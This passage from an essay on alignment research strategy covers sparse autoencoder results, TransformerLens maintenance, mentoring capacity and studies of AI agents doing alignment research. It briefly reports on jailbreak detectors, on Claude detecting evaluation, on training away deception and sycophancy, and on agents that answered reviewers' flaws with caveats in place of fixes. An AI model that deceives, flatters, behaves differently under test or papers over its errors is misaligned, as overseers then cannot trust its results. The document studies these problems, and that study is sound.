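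An ordinary linear probe, which takes little compute to train and doesn't use the autoencoder, worked almost perfectly. A detector that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples. A detector that used about twenty features could fit them but did clearly worse on new jailbreaks. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it kept them as a tool. It found them helpful for spotting accidental patterns in a dataset, such as formatting that differed between the harmful and harmless examples. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a separate 2025 paper, got similar results on such tasks with simpler methods. One researcher objected that Smith and colleagues had tested a broader idea, that a detector works better if it relies on a few understandable concepts. If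 that idea is false, even a perfect autoencoder would have lost to the probe.

Other work has questioned how researchers judged the features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) applied the method to models with random internal settings, which had learned nothing. The usual quality scores were broadly similar to those for trained models. A good score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

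*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders again on artificial data with known features, the kind of test where they had done so well in 2022. This time they recovered only 9% of the features. The two tests used different data, so both results can be correct, but the early success didn't carry over to every reasonable test. As of 2026, sparse autoencoders are still useful for exploring a model, but the original hope that they would recover the model's true features looks much weaker.

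In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave a related reason for his team's change of direction. When Anthropic studied whether a version of Claude detected that it was being tested, a simple way of adjusting the model's internal activity had worked better than complex methods.

### How much of the overlap was waste

Some of the repeated work was avoidable. People rebuilt Conjecture's experiment partly because they couldn't use its code. Their version confirmed the result, but with the original code they could have done so faster and spent the time saved on real models.

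The overlapping work by Cunningham's group and Anthropic was mostly replication. The two groups studied different models, looked at different parts of them and used very different amounts of data, so their agreement is better evidence than either paper alone. But the groups weren't fully independent. They had started from the same theory and the same early report, which Bricken had commented on before its release. Both also relied partly on automatic interpretability scores, so their agreement couldn't reveal a flaw in those scores.

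Nanda's replication was worth the few resources it took because it found something new and gave outsiders working code. The value of the 2025 negative results also depended on repetition. Smith and colleagues found their own result disappointing, but it alone wouldn't have made them change direction. They did so after other groups had reported failures at related tasks, such as removing knowledge from a model or steering its behavior. If one large team had employed all these people, a manager might reasonably have cancelled most of the projects as duplicates.

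In another case, duplicate work was almost entirely wasted. A group had trained sparse autoencoders on a model that plays the board game Othello, then saw another team publish almost identical findings. In a comment under that team's post, the group said it no longer saw any need to write up its own. The comment was only two sentences long and readers couldn't check the details, but without it nobody outside the group would have known that the result had been replicated.

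The larger problem may have been that so many people worked on the same method before testing it against simple alternatives. Smith and colleagues suspect that the interpretability community had invested too much in it. Good communication can't prevent this and may encourage it, since a promising method with free code attracts researchers from many groups. This is another case of correlated bets, and it arose among groups with different employers and funders.

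### TransformerLens

Interpretability researchers also depend on shared software, and one such tool, TransformerLens, began as the work of one person. Nanda wrote it after he left Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research. There was plenty of free software for running or training language models, but he found very little for examining their internals. He modelled its main functions on a private tool he had used at Anthropic.

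A commenter on *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, the maintainer's 2025 funding request on Manifund, counted more than 500 public software projects that relied on the library, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Another supporter called the library invaluable for creating ARENA, a training course in technical AI safety. The number of projects doesn't show how good the resulting research was, but few solo efforts in alignment have probably reached so many users.

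Maintaining the library was harder. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Bryce Meyer describes taking it over part-time after a conversation with Joseph Bloom, who ran a related library for sparse autoencoders. Volunteers had sent in improvements, and many had waited a long time for a reply. Meyer, a software engineer rather than a researcher, cleared the backlog in his first month and merged about 30 contributions from around 20 people. He also removed some new autoencoder code and sent users to Bloom's library, so that two projects wouldn't maintain the same thing.

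Meyer asked for $10,000 to work for two months on a version of TransformerLens that could load new models without anyone rewriting each type by hand, plus $3,000 for someone he was mentoring. Nanda had suggested that he apply, and paid for the two months. The full goal was $30,000, about a fifth of what a year of solo research costs. Further funding later covered full-time work until the end of the year. Then Meyer had to step back, and Jonah Larson, a former colleague, took over in February 2026. Larson announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026) that the new version supported 48 types of model and about 9,000 individual models.

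So one person's work can become common infrastructure. But the library took three maintainers, and the last two joined because somebody happened to know them. Nanda was also an unusual independent researcher, since he had already seen a good internal tool. Many similar libraries were probably abandoned when their creators took jobs. A funder who wants results to accumulate could look for tools that people already use and pay someone to maintain them, which requires much less foresight than picking a new agenda.

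### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Likely cost | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Literature review | About two hours per entry in the 2025 annual review | Researchers cite reviews and correct them, but nobody has measured the time saved |
| Published negative result | Days of writing, once the work is done | Helped persuade Google DeepMind's team to change priorities |
| Common benchmark | Probably months to build, plus repairs | Mixed, since popular scores can mislead |
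| Shared code | About $5,000 a month for one maintainer | More than 500 public projects used TransformerLens |
| End-of-grant report | Perhaps two days of the grantee's time | Almost none |

Reviews can bring people from rival organizations together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has coauthors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. Smith and colleagues refer readers to it for further flaws in sparse autoencoders instead of listing them again. But a review can't cover unpublished work, and it soon goes out of date.

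Publishing negative results looks more worthwhile, partly because researchers can do it informally. Anthropic posts minor findings that will probably never become papers, and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Google DeepMind copied the idea for its own replications and failures. Both companies already have readers, but an unknown grantee's failed experiment may get no attention, so a funder or a review would have to collect such results in one place.

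Benchmarks make results comparable, which scattered groups badly need, but they also spread mistakes. If every group tunes its method to a score that a random model can match, the whole field makes the same mistake. Smith and colleagues found a similar flaw in the standard interpretability score, which weights all features equally. A method can therefore score well even if the features that activate most often make little sense. A new benchmark should at least include a random model and the simplest rival method, as the later tests did.

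To deal with incompatible assumptions, *Disagreements about Alignment* proposes that researchers state what their agenda takes for granted, and that others try to break those assumptions. Its example is Stuart Armstrong's argument that an observer can attribute almost any values to a person, which threatens any plan to have an AI learn human values just by watching what people do. Critics could do much of this work from public documents and approach an agenda's lead only if they found a serious flaw. The essay also suggests conferences about assumptions, though it says they might end in frustration.

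An end-of-grant report is the only one of these remedies aimed mainly at abandoned work. A very short report could cover what the researcher tried, what happened, why she stopped, and where to find the code. Manifund already shows public updates in which grantees describe their progress, next steps and what help they need. Failed grants most need such a report, but their holders have the least reason to write one, so a funder could hold back a small final payment until it arrives.

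If a researcher spends two days writing the report and ten people each spend an hour reading it, it takes a little over three working days in total. The report is worth that time if it has about a 15% chance of saving somebody else a month. The chance is probably lower for a strange agenda that nobody else would try, but it could easily be higher for a popular one, where several newcomers are likely to have the same idea within a year.

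## How to spend scarce mentoring time

A newcomer can learn what others have tried by reading end-of-grant reports, but she needs an experienced researcher to spend some time criticizing her own experiment. Juniors on every team and fellows in every training program also need time from experienced researchers.

### How many people one lead can supervise

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people AI safety organizations need. A major obstacle for technical organizations was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Even an organization with money to hire can give each senior researcher only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. So organizations look for people who need hardly any supervision, and these are usually people who are already senior. They rely heavily on references from researchers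 they trust, because a hiring mistake would waste supervision they can't spare. This partly perpetuates the shortage, because juniors need supervision to become senior.

MATS calls its report a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study. One person conducted and analyzed all the interviews, and MATS rarely reports how many people held a view. MATS also provides mentoring and references, so it has some interest in finding both scarce. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, heard much the same from more than ten hiring managers at small organizations. They most wanted people who could lead work independently from the start. BlueDot has a similar interest because it recommends its own course to readers who want such jobs. The two groups of interviewees may also overlap. But few advertised jobs are for people early in their careers, which is consistent with what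 both organizations heard.

MATS found that some larger organizations had the opposite problem. They could have supervised more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount rules.

The limit on how many people one person can supervise is also less fixed than it sounds. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview from around New Year 2026, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that some people at OpenAI managed 10 to 20 others, and that he believed one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 reports. Meeting each of 18 people for an hour a week takes almost half of a 40-hour week, and an hour is not much for someone who is still learning which problems are worth working on. So a large team can employ many juniors without training many of them to lead.

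MATS's interviewees suggested ways to spend less supervision on unsuitable people. Some wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. Others wanted longer trials, because three months is often too short to tell whether a fellow can work independently or only does well under close supervision. They also wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow. That would help only if mentors became more critical, since MATS's mentors have tended to rate nearly every fellow highly.

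### Advice to people outside teams

Independent researchers also use mentoring time when they ask for comments on drafts, calls about what to try next, and references for the next grant. Each request is small, and nobody tracks the total time they take.

If fifty solo grantees each get an hour of advice every other week, which Adam Gleave thinks is the least most people need, advising them takes 25 hours a week, or 50 if the adviser also reads for an hour before each call. A lead who spends 30% of a 40-hour week on two juniors gives each of them six hours. The fifty grantees together therefore take about as much time as four to eight closely supervised juniors.

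Advising independent grantees takes surprisingly little mentoring time. Closely supervising one junior takes as much time as advising twelve grantees, or six if the adviser prepares for each call. If a quarter of such juniors become leads, only 2 to 4% of grantees need to do so to produce as many leads for the same mentoring time. Nobody has measured the rate for grantees, but 2 to 4% is a low bar. However, twelve grantees would cost about $1.7 million a year, at $144,000 each. A shortage of mentors is therefore a weaker argument against independent bets than it first appears, as long as money is plentiful and most of the grantees had no better option.

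The calculation assumes that light advice works. An adviser who sees a project for an hour every two weeks may not notice that the problem itself is a poor choice. Advice is also harder to share among scattered people. A team lead can explain a tool or a common mistake once, while twelve grantees with unrelated projects need twelve different conversations.

New groups can also add to the supply of mentors, if Marius Hobbhahn is right that people learn to lead by leading. Suppose ten founders each use an hour of advice a week for two years, about 1,000 hours in all, and only one of them becomes a good mentor. That founder would replace those 1,000 hours in under two years by supervising two juniors for six hours a week each. Apollo Research, which now supplies mentors to MATS, shows that a new group can produce mentors. But an inexperienced founder who hires juniors too early may supervise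 them badly.

In a 2023 memo, *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Kidd argued that the field should pursue more lines of research at once and that the main obstacle was a shortage of research leads. Engineers are much easier to train than research leads, because a coding course can use ordinary machine learning tutors. He thought Redwood Research had shrunk partly because it couldn't train or hire enough research managers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, hired five people as soon as one new researcher joined, despite a long hiring freeze.

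Kidd thought good mentoring and a group of peers were the best way to produce leads faster. He wanted newcomers to learn a mentor's view of the problem thoroughly without deferring to it, and he pointed to MATS fellows who had published useful criticism of their mentors' agendas. These cases partly answer Adam Shimi's worry that mentoring makes research more alike. But criticizing an agenda is easier than replacing it, and Kidd's examples leave out the fellows who absorbed their mentors' assumptions.

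### How much difference a mentor makes

Successful scientists often had successful mentors, but this may only be because good students choose good mentors. Randomly assigning students to mentors would test this, but no university is likely to allow it.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, studied the records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They grouped mentors into sets of six who were similar in 11 respects, including field, citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each set later won a scientific prize. The researchers counted only the winner's students who graduated before the prize, and in a stricter version at least ten years before. Those students could hardly have chosen their mentor for the prize, so the six mentors should have attracted students of similar ability.

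Students whose mentors later won a prize were 5.2 times more likely to win one themselves and 4.4 times more likely to enter the American National Academy of Sciences. After Ma and colleagues controlled for other differences, such as the students' own citations and coauthors, the figures fell to 2.1 and 1.4.

The two sets of students found first jobs at similarly ranked universities. The other mentors' students started with more citations a year (37 versus 28), and the future winners' students overtook them only about ten years after graduating. This makes it less likely that the winners had simply picked the strongest students, but doesn't rule it out, because a perceptive student might recognize a mentor's good taste in problems long before a prize committee does. Prizewinners may also help former students win prizes by nominating them.

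Everyone in the study had a mentor, so it compares good mentors with slightly better ones. We can't use it to estimate how much a MATS fellow would lose by having no mentor.

It also found that students did worse when their mentor had more students, and better when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote few of their papers with them. The odds of winning a prize were about 4.5 times higher for students who wrote no papers with their mentor than for those who wrote all of their papers with them. This fits the idea of training first and becoming independent later, although the most able students may simply be the most likely to work independently.

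In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) asked which mentors produce more mentors, an outcome closer to what alignment needs. They studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960, and counted how many students each went on to train. They then compared the real record of who taught whom with shuffled versions that kept everyone's graduation date and number of students.

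| Mentor | Students their students trained, compared with the random trees |
|---|---|
| Trained fewer than three students in total | 37% more |
| Trained ten or more, first third of career | 29% more |
| Trained ten or more, last third of career | 31% fewer |

If similar mathematicians trained three students each on average, a student taught early in a prolific mentor's career would go on to train 3.9, and one taught late would train 2.1. Prolific mentors may have spent less time on each student as they got older, or ambitious students may have preferred rising mathematicians to famous ones. Malmgren and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. The finding is at least encouraging for a young field, where nearly every mentor is early in their career.

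Xing, Fan and colleagues identify another weakness in mentoring studies like these, which have mostly followed people who stayed in academia and ignored those who left. Their study, *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022), used records of 309,654 chemists, neuroscientists and physicists. They counted a student as surviving if the student later trained at least one student of their own, which is much like becoming a research lead. By the 1990s, the survival rate was 30 to 40% lower for students from the largest quarter of groups than for those from the smallest quarter. But survivors of big groups went on to have more students and more citations than survivors of small ones. Roberta Sinatra, one of the researchers, told the University of Copenhagen (2025) that universities need to balance large, high-quality groups with enough support for each student.

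A student should probably read this as a warning about big groups. But because alignment is short of mentors, somewhat larger groups may help the field even if they are worse for most of the people in them. Suppose one mentor trains three people and half of them become mentors, which makes 1.5 new ones. If another mentor trains ten people and the success rate is 35% lower, about a third become mentors, which makes more than three. The larger group wastes more of its juniors' time but produces about twice as many new mentors per existing mentor.

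Mentors could also share a junior. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) used data on more than 95,000 scientists and found that doctoral students with several supervisors later trained more students than those with one. When the supervisors came from very different backgrounds, their students were more likely to train many students of their own, but also more likely to train none. That pattern should appeal to a hits-based funder, which might pay for a fellow with an unusual idea to have two mentors who disagree about alignment.

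### When training new leads pays off

Mentoring juniors takes a lead's time away from research, so it has to produce enough benefit to make up for the lost research time before it is too late to matter.

Suppose 100 leads each spend 30% of their time mentoring two juniors for three years, and a quarter of the 200 juniors then become leads. The mentoring takes 100 × 0.3 × 3, or 90 years of a lead's work. The 50 new leads together do 50 lead-years of work every year, so they make up the 90 lead-years in another 1.8 years, which is 4.8 years after the mentoring starts. If training takes only 18 months and works equally well, it takes 45 lead-years of work, and the new leads make that up 2.4 years after the start.

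With a January 2027 start, those dates are October 2031 and late May 2029. The table shows the total gain or loss in lead-years for different arrival times of very capable AI, assuming human research stops mattering once it arrives.

| Very capable AI arrives at the start of | Three years of training | 18 months of training |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | −60 | −20 |
| 2030 | −90 | +30 |
| 2033 | +60 | +180 |
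| 2047 | +760 | +880 |

Current forecasts cover this whole range. At New Year 2026, Kidd was preparing for a median date of 2033, with a 20% chance of arrival by 2028. In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weaker version. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for people with outstanding forecasting records. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the institute asked about AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its dates are also conditional on such AI arriving before 2100.

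So both plans lose if Metaculus's date for its weaker milestone is the right one to use, and both come out ahead under its date for general AI, though three-year training does so by only about a year. Under the experts' forecast, almost any training is worthwhile. Someone who averages over all these dates will favor mentoring, because the possible gains are much larger than the possible losses. But Kidd thinks the field should worry more about early arrival, since it would leave less time to prepare. If AI comes early, a year of a lead's work in 2028 could be worth far more than a year in 2040 would be if AI comes late.

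Faster training is valuable even if it works much less often. If only 14 of the 200 juniors became leads after 18 months, instead of 50 after three years, their work would still make up for the mentoring time by about the same date. Faster training would be the worse choice if AI came late, because the field would have far fewer leads.

The calculation leaves out important factors, including that some juniors would have become leads anyway. If half of the 50 would have, the three-year version takes 6.6 years to break even and the shorter one takes 3.3.

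Juniors also do useful work while they learn. Each takes up 15% of a lead's time. If supervision raises a junior's output by at least 15% of what a lead produces, the field loses no output to mentoring, even in the first year. That seems achievable for someone who can run good experiments.

Finally, new leads can mentor too. If everyone keeps mentoring the same way, the number of leads grows by half every three years, or about 14% a year. Technical staff grew 21% a year in the 2025 count, so leads would become scarcer relative to staff. If training took 18 months instead of three years, the number of leads would grow by about 31% a year and they would become less scarce.

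### What automation makes scarce

AI systems that run experiments change this calculation, since much of what a junior contributes at first is running experiments for somebody else.

MATS's interviewees expected demand for juniors in such roles to fall within two to five years. They reported that senior engineers already got much more out of AI coding tools because they could spot badly designed code that juniors often accepted. Most of the technical organizations expected Connectors, who start new lines of work, to become more valuable within two years. Kidd expected the greatest demand to be for Amplifiers, who manage and support others. When a reader asked how well the interviewees' 2024 predictions had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked.

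If these expectations are right, a lead with good AI tools gives up more research for each hour of teaching, and a junior whose main skill is running experiments may no longer produce the 15% that makes up for the lead's time supervising. The main reason to supervise someone is then the chance that she later becomes a lead.

Two studies from summer 2026 tested AI agents on research and got very different results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude researched ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic's blog gives the study a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. For each behavior, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method,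 spent about 30 minutes training a small open model with it, received a score and tried again. The agents shared their results but never saw the test questions.

The best methods reduced all ten problems and also worked on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, after up to eight hours of work on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

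The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150. Human direction still made strikingly little difference. Agents did about as well in the 30 runs where they chose their own idea as in the 30 that started from a researcher's.

However, people had already done the research lead's part of the work by choosing the ten problems and building the tests, so the agents always had a clear measure of progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without that help. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 for AI model use and additional money for processors. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' write-ups.

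The agents did all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. Both papers merited clear rejection, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents rejected their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and never made a major change of course. When AI reviewers pointed out basic flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

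This is early evidence, because the study covered only two questions and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one question with a different company's model had the same problems, but newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. Neither agent spent even half of its $3,000, so more computing power would not have fixed their papers. They needed someone to tell them on the second day, as a good supervisor would, that a small artificial dataset couldn't settle the question.

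### Who gains from cheap experiments

On problems with a clear score, the prices in Chen and colleagues' study look good for lone researchers at first. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents cost about $960 for 48 hours, plus the processors for training. That is close to the $1,000 a week for compute in a solo grantee's budget. Kidd said hardly any MATS fellows had been short of compute anyway, and most spent much less than the $12,000 available to them.

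But anyone can start the same agents, and whoever can afford more of them can search further. Chen and colleagues also ran twelve agents for a week on each of two much larger models, which at the same hourly rate costs about $8,000 per model, excluding processors. In another experiment, an agent worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which nobody outside Anthropic could have arranged. Established teams also have plenty of work for agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they and their colleagues at Anthropic have far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. With cheap agents, such a team could work through its own ideas before it needed anyone else's.

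On problems without a clear score, however, easier experiments most help people who can choose a good question and recognize a bad answer. An experienced researcher working alone could do what used to take a small team, without managing anyone. This could make independent bets by such people considerably stronger. A newcomer working alone gets the same help with engineering but still lacks this judgment, as do the agents.

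But she might develop it faster with agents. If they let her test an idea in a week instead of the six months Gleave mentions, she could learn from about 25 results in half a year without a supervisor. This works only if the tests are sound. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, agents abandoned reasonable ideas because of poor tests, and a newcomer who trusted their results would learn the wrong lessons.

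The essay *Alignment is not solved* suggests an approach that requires little judgment. Models could try many things, most of them uninteresting, and researchers could then filter the findings and have models replicate the best ones. This is hits-based funding with agents instead of grantees, and it favors whoever has the most computing power. It also depends on a good filter, and Kirgis and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether AI reviewers can be one. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, but both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one.

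A large number of agents may also make fewer different bets than it seems. Chen and colleagues' agents used the same basic technique, from an influential earlier paper, in 98% of the methods they proposed against sycophancy. Proposals became more varied when a second model rejected those that weren't new enough. This led to much better behavior in a separate test on one problem, but worse behavior on another. So agents can produce unusual methods on request, but people still have to notice when everyone is working on the wrong problem.

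*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives leads a reason to reserve more time for checking results. It argues that much of alignment research involves judgments that are hard to verify, so automated work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The field might then wrongly believe that it had succeeded. If agents produce ten times as many results, the people who can find such errors will have even less time for teaching. Leads could combine checking and teaching by reviewing agents' work with juniors. A fellow who spends a morning finding out why an impressive result is wrong practices the judgment she needs, and the lead gets help with the checking.
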